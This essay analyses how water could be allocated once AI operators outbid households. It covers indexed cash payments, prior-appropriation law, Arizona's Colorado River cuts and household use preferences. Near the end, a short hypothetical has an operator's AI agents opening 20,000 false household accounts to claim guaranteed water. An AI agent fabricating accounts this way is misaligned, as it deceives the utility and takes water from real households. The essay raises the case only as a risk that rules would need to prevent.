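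That comparison concerns something producers can make more of. For a fixed resource, Song considers points that people can spend only on that resource and cannot transfer. Someone with 1% of the points gets 1% of the resource, so equal points mean equal access, however rich anyone is. But points block useful trades. Suppose one person wants a large garden and a neighbour would rather have a holiday. With money they could both get what they want, but with points each gets the same amount of land. Giving more points to people who say they need more would help, but it would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

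Markets allow these trades, but they also carry over existing inequalities. In Song's simulations, the market did better than points only when people with little cash tended to own more of the fixed resource. Points did better when that tendency was weak enough or reversed. In practice, people with more money generally own more land, which favours points. Still, a government that wants everyone to have enough water need not give everyone an equal share.

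### A payment that loses its value

Suppose a household needs 10 cubic metres of water a month, at 5 dollars each, and 100 dollars' worth of other goods. A government can support it with a fixed payment of 150 dollars, with a payment that rises with the price of water, or with the water itself and 100 dollars in cash. At first all three are worth the same. Then AI operators bid up the price of water, and other prices stay the same.

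| Price per cubic metre | Fixed payment of $150 | Payment indexed to water | Water in kind and $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10 m³ and $100 left | $150: 10 m³ and $100 left | 10 m³ and $100 |
| $10 | 10 m³ and $50 left | $200: 10 m³ and $100 left | 10 m³ and $100 |
| $15 | 10 m³ and nothing left | $250: 10 m³ and $100 left | 10 m³ and $100 |
| $20 | 7.5 m³ and nothing left | $300: 10 m³ and $100 left | 10 m³ and $100 |

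The fixed payment leaves the household in the same position as a Bengal labourer. The indexed payment protects it completely and is slightly better than receiving the water itself, because if water costs 20 dollars per cubic metre, a household that gets by on 8 cubic metres can keep the remaining 40 dollars.

The payment has to be indexed to the price of water, but governments usually adjust benefits to the general cost of living. Suppose the average consumer spends 5% of their budget on water and the rest on things that AI makes cheaper. If water quadruples in price and everything else halves, the general index falls by 32.5%, and the 150-dollar payment drops to about 101 dollars. That buys 5 cubic metres of water, even less than the fixed payment would have bought.

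An indexed payment can also become very expensive, but for a state that owns the water, it costs the same as reserving water for households. Suppose a valley has 60,000 households and a million cubic metres of water a month, and AI operators will buy any amount at 20 dollars a cubic metre. The households need 600,000 cubic metres, which costs 12 million dollars. If the state owns the river, it can sell all the water for 20 million, give the households 12 million to buy their share, and keep 8 million. If it instead reserves 600,000 cubic metres for the households and sells the other 400,000, it also keeps 8 million.

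If private owners hold the water, taxpayers must pay the 12 million, and much of it goes to the owners as scarcity rent. A reserve would avoid that bill but would require taking water from the owners or paying them for it. Weitzman deliberately left the proceeds out of the model but warned that they "might just be the most relevant consideration of all."

Giving people cash can also raise the price of the resource they need. In Song's model, transferring money raises the price of the fixed resource if the recipient spends more of an extra dollar on it than the payer would have. Poor households may well do so if they are short of water or living space. They still end up with more of the resource, but less than they would have got at the old price.

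These payments need funding, and taxes on work are the largest source of government revenue. To replace those taxes, *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, a percentage surcharge on spending on AI models. Only final customers would pay it, and governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would benefit too. The proposal is for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. It does not cover a later stage in which AI also consumes resources for its own purposes, when people would face the stiffest competition for water and land.

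### Who controls the source of the income

A payment also depends on whoever makes it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it, meaning assets such as companies, machines and buildings. From least control to most, they are:

- **Philanthropy.** Owners give some of their income away because they choose to.
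- **Universal basic income.** The state pays everyone cash. People can influence the companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares and distributes the dividends, as Alaska does. It can vote as a shareholder and still collects its dividends if a company moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital.** People own shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them, and receive the dividends directly.
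- **Universal basic capital with "kill switches".** People can also physically direct or shut down some of the equipment they own, much as workers can go on strike.

The ranking is rough. A state fund that uses its votes aggressively could give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders acting separately.

Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons not to simply give people cash and let them buy shares. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everyone by stopping a few owners from becoming too powerful, but individuals have little reason to consider this when they invest. A large fund may also be able to invest more cheaply, or in companies that aren't open to small investors. Similar reasons could apply to water. A household might sell its claim for too little, and a town might suffer if enough of its residents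 did the same.

Shares in AI companies would give people some protection against being outbid by those companies, since profits that pay for high bids could also pay dividends. But this protection is unreliable, because a company might spend its profits on more computers, or people might own shares in a different company from the one outbidding them. By contrast, a right to 10 cubic metres of water a month covers a household's water however high the price goes, but leaves the household exposed to the price of everything else.

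## Serving the oldest claims first

A household with a right to 10 cubic metres of water gets none in a month when the river runs out before the household's turn. Under prior appropriation, the oldest rights come first, regardless of price. If the household's right dates from 1950 and a data centre's from 2026, the household gets its water first, even if the data centre would pay a hundred times as much.

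### How a priority date works

A farmer who wants a right first diverts water from the stream, usually by building a dam or digging a ditch. The farmer must then put the water to beneficial use, meaning a purpose that the law accepts as worthwhile, such as irrigation, mining or supplying a town. Beneficial use also limits the size of the right. If the ditch can carry 100 units of water but the crops need only 60, the right is for 60. (Some states now also count leaving water in a river for fish or recreation as a beneficial use.)

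The right's priority date is generally the date when the farmer appropriated the water. Hobbs (2002), in *Priority*, explains that a court decree confirms such a right but does not create it. In Colorado, however, rights filed in one year rank behind all those filed in earlier years, and the date of first use decides the order only between rights filed in the same year. A farmer who began irrigating in 1890 can therefore rank behind a neighbour who started later but filed in an earlier year.

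The dates of the claims matter only in a shortage, when a senior user who is not getting enough water can make a "call" on the river. Suppose the farmer has a right to 60 units and only 50 reach the ditch. After the call, a state official must order the most junior user upstream to stop taking water, then the next most junior, until the farmer has 60. A junior user can't avoid the order by showing greater need or offering the state more money.

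The official can refuse a call that would be futile. Suppose a junior user takes 5 units from a point far upstream, and all 5, if left in the river, would soak into a dry stretch of its bed before reaching the senior user's farm. Shutting off the junior would waste the water without helping the senior, so the junior may go on using it.

### Why courts favoured the first user

In *Irwin v. Phillips* (1855), the California Supreme Court heard a dispute over a stream that Irwin had diverted into a canal to supply miners elsewhere. Phillips and others later took up mining claims on the stream's banks, below the canal, and argued that the water should flow past them in its natural channel. The federal government owned the land. The court reasoned that California had allowed people both to dig for gold and to divert streams, so neither activity outranked the other and the earlier claim won. Miners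 who arrived later had to accept the land as they found it, with much of its water already diverted.

This is an argument for using dates to break a tie. It works for a canal owner and a miner who both want to make money from gold, but it doesn't justify putting an early gold mine ahead of a later family's drinking water.

In *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* (1882), landowners along the St. Vrain Creek in Colorado lost to a company whose ditch carried water from the South St. Vrain to farms in another valley. When water ran short in 1879, the landowners, who were downstream, tore out part of the company's dam. They argued that owning land beside the creek gave them the better right to its water, and that nobody should be able to take water out of its own valley.

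The Colorado Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Land in such a dry climate was worth little without irrigation. Settlers had built houses and cultivated thousands of acres on the understanding that the law would protect their water, and much of the value of this work would disappear if the court abandoned priority. This is a stronger argument than the one in *Irwin* because it gives a reason to protect early users even when the claims are not equal, since they would lose what they have built.

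### One shortage divided three ways

Suppose four users share a river. A farm holds an 1890 right to 60 units a month, a firm holds a 1905 right to 30, a town holds a 1950 right to 20, and a settlement holds a 2020 right to 10. Their rights total 120 units, but in a drought the river carries only 80. Residents need at least 8 units in the town and 4 in the settlement for drinking, cooking and washing.

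| User | Claim | By date | In proportion | Household minimums first, then by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, 1890 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Firm, 1905 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Town, 1950 | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 8 |
| Settlement, 2020 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 4 |

If the water is allocated by date, the farm gets its full 60 units and the firm gets the remaining 20. If it is shared proportionally, everyone gets two-thirds of their claim. Under the third rule, households get 12 units before anyone else, then the farm gets 60 and the firm gets the remaining 8. The water for the household minimums comes entirely from the firm's share, because the firm is the most junior user that would otherwise have got any.

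The rules also differ in how low the river can fall before households run short:

| Rule | Flow that covers the town's minimum | Flow that covers the settlement's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| By date | 98 | 114 |
| In proportion | 48 | 48 |
| Household minimums first | 12 for both | 12 for both |

Sharing in proportion leaves households exposed to new claims, even though it looks much kinder to them than going by date. Suppose an AI operator obtains a right to another 120 units in 2026. Claims now total 240, so even in a normal month, when the river carries 120, everyone gets only half their claim. The town's supply falls from 20 units to 10, and in the drought it falls to 6.7, which is below the minimum.

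When claims are served in order of date, the operator comes last. It gets nothing in either month, and nobody else loses anything, even if the operator claims a thousand units. This is the main attraction of seniority in an economy where AI operators might grow very quickly. Seniority doesn't help the town in the drought, though, because the town had no water to protect.

### Arizona's bargain of 1968

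Phoenix and Tucson are in a similar position to the town. Their supply from the Colorado River has junior priority, and several million people live in the area that depends on it.

In a normal year, California may use 4.4 million acre-feet of the river's water, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 300,000. (An acre-foot is about 1.23 million litres.) Arizona secured its share by fighting California in court, but most of its people live far from the river. To get the water to them, Arizona needed Congress to approve the Central Arizona Project, a system of canals and pumps that now runs for 336 miles.

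Arizona won approval for the canal in 1968. In Lake Powell Chronicle's *Business as usual for the Colorado River*, the law professor Jason Robison says Arizona had to agree that California would get its water before the canal in a shortage. The canal's supply could fall to zero, except for the water that belongs to tribes, who have some of the oldest rights on the river.

The canal's low rank therefore results partly from a political deal. Hobbs points out that priority by date may apply only within a state, because agreements and court decrees divide rivers between states. The canal's operator, Central Arizona Project, also disputes how far the deal goes. In comments on a federal draft, it objected that Arizona never agreed to rank below the Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming).

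Within Arizona, the canal also ranks below farm districts beside the river, such as those around Yuma. When Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet in 2025, canal users bore nearly all of the cut. According to Central Arizona Project, the cut was about 18% of the state's Colorado River supply but 30% of the canal's.

However, farms that get their water from the canal, apart from those on tribal land, rank below the cities that share it. They lost most of their deliveries in 2022, The San Juan Daily Star reported. Irrigation districts beside the river had older rights. According to a University of Arizona update for growers (2023), they would continue to receive their water, while districts in central Arizona that had lost their canal water would get none back in 2024.

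The central Arizona farms lost their water first, which protected Phoenix and Tucson. Now that the farms have little left to lose, deeper cuts reach the cities. PBS News reported in August 2026 that Phoenix could lose some municipal and industrial water for the first time, while farmers around Yuma might avoid cuts altogether. Over 80% of Arizonans live in the three counties that the canal serves, according to the online guide *Colorado River Shortage*. But Yuma's water also feeds many people, since the region grows about 90% of the leafy greens that North Americans eat in winter.

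### The cuts of August 2026

By August 2026, the Colorado River's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The seven states that share the river had failed to agree on new rules, so the federal government issued its own. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to Arizona, California and Nevada until 2036, but does not fix each state's share.

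The shares for the first two years are in a companion document, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), which cuts the three states' supply by 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028. Press accounts differ. For example, *Feds finalize Colorado River plan. Here's how much Arizona will lose* (Loomis, 2026) gives 1.25 million acre-feet as the reduction over two years. But the guidelines and the Bureau of Reclamation's announcement, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), are both clear that the cut applies each year.

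The last column below shows what each state would lose if all three gave up the same proportion of their normal share.

| State | Normal share (acre-feet) | Annual cut | Cut as a percentage | Cut if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% | 467,000 |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% | 733,000 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% | 50,000 |

The result lies between seniority and equal sacrifice. Arizona loses about 293,000 acre-feet more than it would under a proportional rule, and California loses that much less. But California would have lost nothing if it had insisted on its seniority. It took no cut in 2026, when Arizona went without 18% of its allocation. The Associated Press' *Arizona, Nevada and Mexico will again get less Colorado River water* explains that California's senior rights make it the last to lose water.

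The state of the reservoirs is one likely reason a senior user would give up 440,000 acre-feet. If Lake Mead falls below 950 feet above sea level, Hoover Dam can release much less water, and a senior right is no use if the water can't get past the dam. California also had to consider what would happen if the canal serving Phoenix and Tucson ran dry. In that sense, priority worked as the bargaining threat that Tarlock described.

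The split depends on an agreement among the three states. Without one, the Secretary of the Interior divides the same total under "applicable law", a phrase open to dispute. Interior's environmental study had compared several plans, some dividing shortages by priority and others in proportion. It also modelled larger cuts in 2027 and 2028, using the states' own plan for the first 1.5 million acre-feet and Interior's reading of the law for the rest. According to PBS News' *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal*, priority would matter more for cuts beyond that amount and generally favours California. However, Interior said its modelling did not commit it to dividing future cuts that way.

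A cut of 3 million acre-feet would take 40% of the three states' combined allocation. Tom Buschatzke, Arizona's water director, told a public meeting that the cut would take about 66% of Arizona's allocation. The Arizona Daily Star reported in September 2026 that it would probably end all canal deliveries to Phoenix and Tucson.

Nevada has sued the federal government, saying that the Las Vegas region could lose up to 70% of its Colorado River water in the next decade and be unable to meet basic needs. Arizona joined the lawsuit in October (Heath, 2026, *Drawing a line in the sand*). The federal plan is a weak example of a settled rule because it is a temporary compromise that two of the three states are challenging in court.

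A city that loses canal water may also have other sources. The Colorado River supplies about 40% of the water Phoenix delivers, and the city can draw on groundwater and another river system. An official quoted in WNYC's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up* said the cuts would not threaten deliveries to homes. Smaller places have fewer alternatives. Cave Creek, a town of about 5,000 people near Phoenix, gets nearly all its water from the Colorado and has capped growth, reopened old wells and made deals for other supplies.

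The cuts may also save less water than they appear to. They are taken from the three states' legal entitlement, which is more than the states have used in any year since 2014. After the cut they may use 6.25 million acre-feet a year, but their average use from 2022 to 2026, including a forecast for 2026, is only about 6.04 million. Jack Schmidt, a river researcher, told the Star that the plan "essentially prays for lots of snow." Buschatzke replied that use has been low partly because of conservation agreements that are about to end, so without the new cuts it would rise again. That is a reasonable defence of the cuts, but they are still too small to refill the reservoirs, and ranking claims does not by itself limit them to the water in the river.

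### The case for seniority

Charles Wilkinson, a law professor, published a mock obituary for prior appropriation in 1991. Ten years later, Hobbs argued that priority mattered more than ever, because a right has little value if nobody will shut off junior users to honour it. If officials do not enforce priorities, water goes to whoever can reach it first, and people start taking it for themselves, as the landowners did when they tore out the Left Hand company's dam.

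A date is also easy to check. An official with a list of dates and quantities can decide whom to shut off without judging whether a hospital needs water more than a power station. A farmer whose claim dates from 1890 would not have to prove the value of the farm. Deciding by need may be fairer, but it gives rich users more to argue about, and AI operators could afford to argue every case.

Certainty also helps people invest. Suppose the river in the earlier example carries 120 units in most years but 80 in every fourth year, and fruit trees die if they miss a season's water. If the oldest claims are served first, the farm always gets 60 units and can use all of them on trees. If users share shortages in proportion to their claims, the farm gets only 40 units in the dry year, so it can safely plant trees on only two-thirds of its land. The other users do badly in dry years under seniority,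 but they know their priority in advance, so the town can drill wells or store water before a drought, much as Phoenix has kept other supplies.

Farmers need this certainty to plan. Those in Yuma have high-priority water rights but don't know what rules will apply after 2028. John Boelts, who farms there, told PBS News that a likely reprieve of two years was not enough for long-term plans. Citrus and date trees take years to produce a commercial crop, so farmers are reluctant to plant more of them.

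Hobbs concedes that this security may let senior users use water inefficiently while junior users go without. Critics cited by Tarlock say that prior appropriation commits too much water to marginal farming, leaving too little for growing cities and damaged rivers. Tarlock finds this argument powerful but does not think it justifies abolishing the system. Any replacement would also need predictable property rules, and changing the law would be politically difficult, with uncertain benefits. Tarlock instead expects priority to last as a way to settle small disputes and to help determine compensation when water is transferred.

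Certainty is the most relevant of these arguments to an AI economy. A household cannot plan around a water supply that shrinks whenever an AI operator builds another data centre. But an early date is only one way to make a claim dependable. In the shortage example, a guaranteed minimum gave the town and settlement a more dependable supply than their dates did.

### Old dates in an AI economy

If a government today ranked water claims from oldest to newest, existing people and their towns would mostly come ahead of AI operators that had yet to arrive. The ranking would protect those people however rich the operators became. It would also be easier to introduce than a new system of payments, since the law already works this way in much of the western United States.

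But most people buy their water from a city, a company or a local water district, and that supplier holds the water right. A data centre that buys water from the same city draws on the same right, so the city's early date doesn't protect households against it. The city would need a separate rule about which customers to serve first.

People born later are harder to protect. Suppose everyone had a personal right dating from birth, and AI operators had rights dating from 2030. Someone born in 2031 would then rank behind the operators for life, and by 2130 so would almost everyone alive. Letting people inherit early rights would help, but the total amount of water those rights cover would not grow. If two parents with 1 unit each had four children, each child would inherit half a unit. People whose parents had no early right, including many immigrants, would inherit nothing.

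Giving the right to a town avoids some of this, because a baby born there shares the town's date. But the quantity is still fixed. The town in the example has a right to 20 units, and its residents need at least 8. If its population tripled, they would need at least 24, and the 4 or more extra units would require a new right that ranked behind everyone else's. Colorado has a partial remedy. As Hobbs notes, a city there can obtain a conditional right to water that it reasonably expects to need. This could secure an early date for people not yet born, if the city predicted their numbers well and unclaimed water remained.

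Seniority could also favour AI operators where nobody has claimed a resource yet. A firm with thousands of AI workers could survey a river, file for a right and design a pumping station before a small town could prepare its own claim. The requirement to use the water would slow the firm down, but a large data centre might have no trouble meeting it. The problem would be greater in space, where AI operators might be the first to use almost every resource.

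AI operators that had built data centres in reliance on their rights could also use the argument in *Coffin*. The Colorado court protected the irrigators because they had spent heavily in the belief that their water was secure. In 2060, an operator with a 20-billion-dollar data centre could make the same argument against a town that had grown up since it was built. The argument applies to whoever invested first, whether or not they are human.

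People could also lose priority by agreeing to a lower rank, even if their claims aren't newer. Arizona accepted a low rank in 1968 because it wanted a canal, and residents born decades later are living with the result. A town that badly needed jobs or tax revenue might likewise agree to let a data centre take water first in a drought. The town would benefit at once but might not face the resulting shortages for fifty years.

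An AI operator may not need to arrive early or strike such a bargain, because it can buy an old right. Hobbs counts this kind of transfer among the benefits of priority, because it lets new users take water under a senior date and put it to new purposes without the state seizing it. But if an AI operator bought the farm's 1890 right and the law let it keep the date, the operator would get 60 of the river's 80 units in the drought, and the town would still get nothing.

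## Ranking household needs above other uses

A use preference ranks claims by purpose rather than by seniority. If drinking and washing come first, an AI operator cannot gain priority over households by buying an old water right for its servers. The household needs of new residents, including newborns, also rank equally with those of the families who have lived in the area longest.

In the drought example with four users, the rule that served household minimums first was a use preference, and dates decided only who got the rest. Such rules are common. Chile gave human consumption priority in 2022, and many countries put homes ahead of factories when gas runs short. Western American states have had use preferences since the 1870s, but courts there have often given households much less than the laws' wording suggests.

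### Thirst and natural wants

Islamic law has long recognised a right of thirst, which lets people and their animals drink from a source even if someone else has the right to irrigate from it. The right extends to some private wells. Under the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, owners could normally keep strangers off their land, but if there was no other water nearby, they had to bring some out or let people in to drink. Owners lost little water this way, since drinking takes far less than irrigating a field.

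American riparian law drew a similar distinction in *Evans v. Merriweather* (1842), which *Use Preferences for Water* (Beck 2000) counts among the early classics. Evans and Merriweather each ran a mill on the same stream in Illinois. During a drought in 1837, one of Evans's employees diverted all the water and the stream dried up. The Illinois Supreme Court divided human wants into natural ones, which people must satisfy to stay alive, and artificial ones, which add to their comfort and prosperity. Drinking, household use and water for cattle were natural wants, and each landowner in turn could use up the whole stream for them. Milling was an artificial want, so a jury had to decide whether Evans had taken more than a fair share.

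Giving a family with a few cows the right to a whole stream did little harm. But the rule did not share drinking water fairly. If two households both needed the last of it, the few legal authorities on the point favour the one upstream.

Judges also had trouble deciding which wants were natural. The Illinois court thought irrigation would qualify in a hot, dry country, but later courts hesitated to go that far. One legal scholar read the rule as covering animals that fed the household but not a herd raised for market. In a 1991 Iowa case, the court sided with a farm that wanted water for livestock over a neighbour who wanted a wetland to rent to four hunters for 1,000 dollars a year, but it did not mention how many animals the farm had.

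### What a preference can mean

Judges developed prior appropriation without any ranking by use, so western states added rankings through their constitutions and statutes.

| State | Who comes first in a shortage | Payment to senior users, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (constitution, 1876) | Households, then farms, then manufacturers | No mention |
| Oregon (statute, 1893) | Households, then farms, then manufacturers | No mention |
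| Idaho (constitution) | Households; farms ahead of manufacturers; mines ahead of both in organised mining districts | Subject to the laws on taking private property |
| Nebraska (constitution, 1920) | Households, then farms, then manufacturers | Required |

Even where two states rank the same uses in the same order, the effect can differ. In the drought example, going by date left nothing for the town and settlement, whose households need 12 units. A household preference could change this in three ways:

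- Officials give the households 12 of the firm's 20 units, and nobody pays the firm.
- The town and settlement can force the firm to give up 12 units, but they must pay for them.
- Officials favour households only when choosing between applications for new permits. The existing users have already claimed all the water, so the households still get nothing.

Arizona's list works in the third way. When applications compete, the state's water director must put household and municipal uses first, then irrigation and livestock, then power and mining. Utah officials can go further and protect a preferred use that does not exist yet. In 1943 the Utah Supreme Court let them reject an application to use water for power because a planned public irrigation project might need it. But Frank Trelease, a law school dean who surveyed the western lists in 1955, pointed out that choosing among applications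 accomplishes little once users have claimed nearly all the water in a stream.

### Why cities had to pay

In 1908 the city of Montpelier, Idaho, began taking water from a creek for its new waterworks, two miles above the ditch of a flour mill that had used the creek since 1891. The mill needed ten cubic feet of water per second, which in a dry season was the creek's entire flow. The mill complained that it had to stop for five hours a day on about fifteen days that winter. A trial judge awarded it 250 dollars and ordered the city not to interfere with its supply. The city appealed, arguing that household use outranked manufacturing regardless of which use began first.

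In *Montpelier Milling Co. v. City of Montpelier* (1911), the Idaho Supreme Court agreed that household use ranked higher, but only to the extent that the city could take the mill's water if it paid. The court noted that the constitution also gave the better right to whoever came first, and that its preferences were subject to the rules on taking private property. The city also relied on its shares in an irrigation company with rights from 1864. But the company took its water below the mill, after the mill had used it and returned it to the creek, so the city could not move that right upstream if doing so would harm the mill.

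Colorado's constitution ranks water uses without mentioning payment, but the state's courts require preferred users to compensate those whose water they take. In *Town of Sterling v. Pawnee Extension Ditch Co.* (1908), the Colorado Supreme Court held that water rights are property "in the full sense of that term", and another clause of the constitution forbids taking property without compensation. The court added that it would be hazardous to start any business that relied on water if a town could later take the water for nothing. Nebraska's Supreme Court took a similar view of an older preference law in 1914. In 1920 the state added the requirement to its constitution, which says a preferred user must pay "just compensation" to a lower-ranked user.

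Beck thinks the Colorado decision was sound for anyone who started using water before 1876, but not for those who came later. A manufacturer who built a mill in 1890 could have read the constitution and known that households came first. Beck concludes the judges were making policy. They feared nobody would invest in manufacturing if a farmer who arrived a week later could take the water.

Idaho treats families with their own wells more generously than it treated Montpelier. Schroeder, Ure and Liljefelt (2011), in *Domestic Groundwater Exemptions*, explain that a household there can use up to 13,000 gallons a day (about 49,000 litres) from a well without a permit. A senior user's call has no effect on such a well unless the caller also has an exempt household well. Washington state also exempts small household wells from permits, but still cuts them off to satisfy senior users. Nebraska's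 Supreme Court held in *Prather v. Eisenmann* (1978) that farmers, who rank below households on the list, had to pay damages after their irrigation pumps reduced the pressure in their neighbours' household wells.

### Two cases that households lost

Glenn and Joy Phillips had a 1947 right to household water in Yamhill County, Oregon, and a landowner downstream had a 1919 right to irrigation water. In August and September 1967 there was not enough water for both. The watermaster, the local official who distributes water, threatened to cut off the couple's supply and empty the pond where they stored it. They sued, relying on Oregon's 1893 preference for household use, and a trial judge ruled for them.

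The Oregon Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Phillips v. Gardner* (1970). It reasoned that Oregon's 1909 water code set each right's priority by the date of its application and repealed any earlier law that conflicted with it. The code did not mention the 1893 preference. But priority matters only in a shortage, and if purpose decided who got water in every shortage, dates would only rank users of the same kind. The judges found it hard to believe that legislators had wanted such a complicated scheme without mentioning it. They acknowledged that the couple's "humanistic arguments" might be appealing.

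Utah has a scheme much like the one the judges thought strange. When water is scarce there, household use comes first and farming second, and priority dates decide between people who use water for the same purpose. Oregon law now contains the words that the judges could not find. Once a severe drought is declared, a state commission may prefer human consumption "notwithstanding the priority of water rights" (Or. Rev. Stat. § 536.750). The commission used this power in Klamath County in 2014 (Oregon Administrative Rules 690-022-0020). According to Housel's *When the Rivers Run Dry*, Utah and Oregon are the only prior appropriation states that apply their preferences in a shortage, although Idaho's protection of household wells has a similar effect.

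Texas once had a much stronger preference. From 1931, anyone who obtained a new water right for a purpose other than household or municipal use could later lose the water to a city without compensation. Beck reports that apparently nobody ever applied this law, and the legislature repealed it in 1997.

In 2011 Texas legislators gave the state's environmental agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, power to suspend water rights in a drought. The agency had to act "in accordance with" the rights' priority by date and follow a list of preferred uses "to the greatest extent practicable". It concluded that it could exempt cities and power plants with junior (more recent) rights from suspension.

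In late 2012 Dow Chemical, which held senior water rights near the mouth of the Brazos River, asked the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to restrict junior users so that Dow could get its water. The agency suspended the rights of 845 permit holders, 716 of whom were irrigating crops, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. It let cities and power plants with junior rights keep drawing water if they reported their daily use and showed that they had looked for other supplies. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that Dow wanted the agency to cut off more users. The Texas Farm Bureau sued the agency and won.

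The agency lost again in *Texas Commission on Environmental Quality v. Texas Farm Bureau* (2015), decided by the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas. The judges reasoned that the law's phrase "in accordance with" leaves no room for exceptions, whereas "practicable" does, so the agency could consider preferred uses only within the order of dates. The agency objected that a small hospital could then lose its water before a recreational fishing pond did. The judges replied that the law was binding even if it seemed unwise. They also rejected the claim that a general duty to protect public health allowed the agency to suspend rights out of order, because another part of the water code already covered urgent threats to health.

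A city without water can ask for an emergency transfer of someone else's water right, but it must pay the market value of the water and any damage the transfer causes. TCEQ asked for a change in the law in *Authority to Protect Public Health, Safety, and Welfare During Droughts* (2021) because some towns have no other practical source. The agency had not yet needed to cut off a city or power plant with junior rights since the ruling, so the harm to households was still only a risk.

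The farmers had a reasonable complaint. Some had older rights than the cities that kept pumping, and they received nothing for the water they gave up. The water was also used for more than drinking and washing, since a city's supply also serves lawns, offices and factories.

### Data centres on city water

A preference for municipal water supply could protect data centres as well as homes. Municipal systems provide 97% of the water that data centres use, according to the Water Foundation.

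Suppose in the drought example the town's homes use 8 of its 20 units and a new data centre on the same pipes uses the other 12. The settlement still claims 10 units and needs 4 of them. After the preferred uses are met, the rest of the river's 80 units is divided according to the dates of the claims.

| User | Municipal supply first | Basic household needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in the town | 8 | 8 |
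| Data centre in the town | 12 | 0 |
| Settlement | 10 | 4 |
| Farm, 1890 | 50 | 60 |
| Firm, 1905 | 0 | 8 |

Under a municipal preference, the data centre receives the full amount requested even though it arrived last, while the farm loses 10 units and the firm gets nothing. The homes receive no more than they would under the narrower rule.

In an older line of riparian cases, courts refused to treat a city as one large household. In *Pernell v. City of Henderson* (1941), the North Carolina Supreme Court relied on a legal treatise that based the household preference on the needs of a single person and the small effect on others. Thousands of people organised as a city could not claim the same right. This rule stops factories on city water from benefiting from the household preference, but it also excludes the homes that the city supplies. Most western priority lists, by contrast, put household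 and municipal uses together at the top. North Dakota's 1963 list did not mention cities, but its 1977 list ranked municipal use second, above livestock, irrigation and industry.

Some laws separate household use from a city's other water uses. Under Iowa's emergency list, industry is cut off before "human consumption and sanitation", even when both get their water from a public supplier. On Oregon's South Umpqua River, *Oregon Revised Statutes* 536.310 puts a city's needs ahead of the water the state keeps in the river, but only if the city restricts the extra water to direct human consumption and enforces the restriction. A State of Oregon drought rule for Klamath County requires anyone who uses its preference to stop unrelated water uses. They can use the preference only as a defence, not to make a call on other people's water.

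These rules could exclude data centres quite well if the city meters its large customers and is willing to cut them off, though a city that relies on a data centre for tax revenue might be unwilling. Protections for power stations leave another gap. Iowa protects water for generating the public's electricity longer than water for industry, and Texas tried to spare power plants from cuts. A data centre that draws electricity from the grid would benefit from both protections, even if its own water were cut off.

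Giving a city high priority for water also does not help a family that cannot pay its water bill. Housel points out that poor city households usually hold no water rights, and their supplier may shut them off while their neighbours still have water. Housel therefore proposes subsidies for these households as well as use preferences. Data centres could make the problem worse. The Water Foundation warns that residents may have to pay for the larger pipes and treatment plants that data centres need.

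### When an AI agent is the customer

Suppose an AI agent runs a woman's household and pays the bill for the water she drinks. The preference for household needs should cover that water, since it makes no difference who pays the bill. But the agent also runs on servers in a data centre, which uses water to cool them while the agent plans her meals. The operator could argue that this is household use too. By that reasoning, nearly all cooling water would qualify, since most servers provide a service to someone.

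A definition based on need is narrower. The Nebraska Revised Statutes (2023) define household use of groundwater as what people require for "health, fire control, and sanitation", plus water for ordinary farm animals. Water used to run an AI agent that plans meals would fail this test, but water for an agent that monitors a person's heart or sends out fire engines might pass. Operators could use those examples to argue for a broader definition, and courts have stretched categories before. In 1994 the South Dakota Supreme Court allowed a wildlife refuge to use an irrigation right for waterfowl marshes, because the water helped plants to grow.

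A safer rule would define household water by its physical use, as water that people drink, cook with or wash in. Water that cools a machine would not count, even when the machine is doing something useful for a person. A government that wanted to protect the servers behind heart monitors could list them separately and limit how much water they get.

Agents might also register households that do not exist. Suppose a utility serves the valley's 60,000 households and guarantees each account 10 cubic metres a month. If an operator's agents opened 20,000 false accounts, they could claim 200,000 cubic metres a month, a third of the amount guaranteed to the real households. The utility would have to count residents instead of accounts and check that they were real people.

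An operator could even claim priority for water on behalf of the AI systems themselves. The judges in *Evans* counted water for cattle as a natural want because without it "both man and beast will perish". A server without cooling shuts down, but it can usually restart when the water returns, and an operator can often cool it with air instead.

### Whether preferences are worth having

Beck would keep only two general preferences, for household use and for leaving enough water in rivers to sustain them. Anything more is probably unnecessary outside droughts and other emergencies. For those emergencies, Beck wants a detailed list so that people know in advance who will lose water.

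This is close to a model water code that the American Society of Civil Engineers published in 1997 for eastern states. After setting aside a minimum flow for the river, officials following the code would serve human consumption and sanitation first. Next would come water needed to keep livestock alive or to save crops and equipment from damage, and then everything else. A data centre might argue that it belongs in the second group because its servers would overheat, but even in that group it would rank behind human consumption and sanitation.

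The code's drafters kept the list short because they thought longer ones "generally reflect political clout rather than rational water management". The special place Idaho gives mining may be an example. AI operators with enough political influence could get computing onto such a list, perhaps by presenting it as a service that hospitals and emergency crews rely on.

Oeltjen and Fischer, two earlier scholars whom Beck cites, objected that use preferences stop water from moving to its most valuable use in the market. This is a good argument against permanently ranking farms above factories. But they still saw a good case for giving individual household use absolute priority, because a small farmer or rural resident may not be able to afford a senior user's water. The household in the auction had the same problem.

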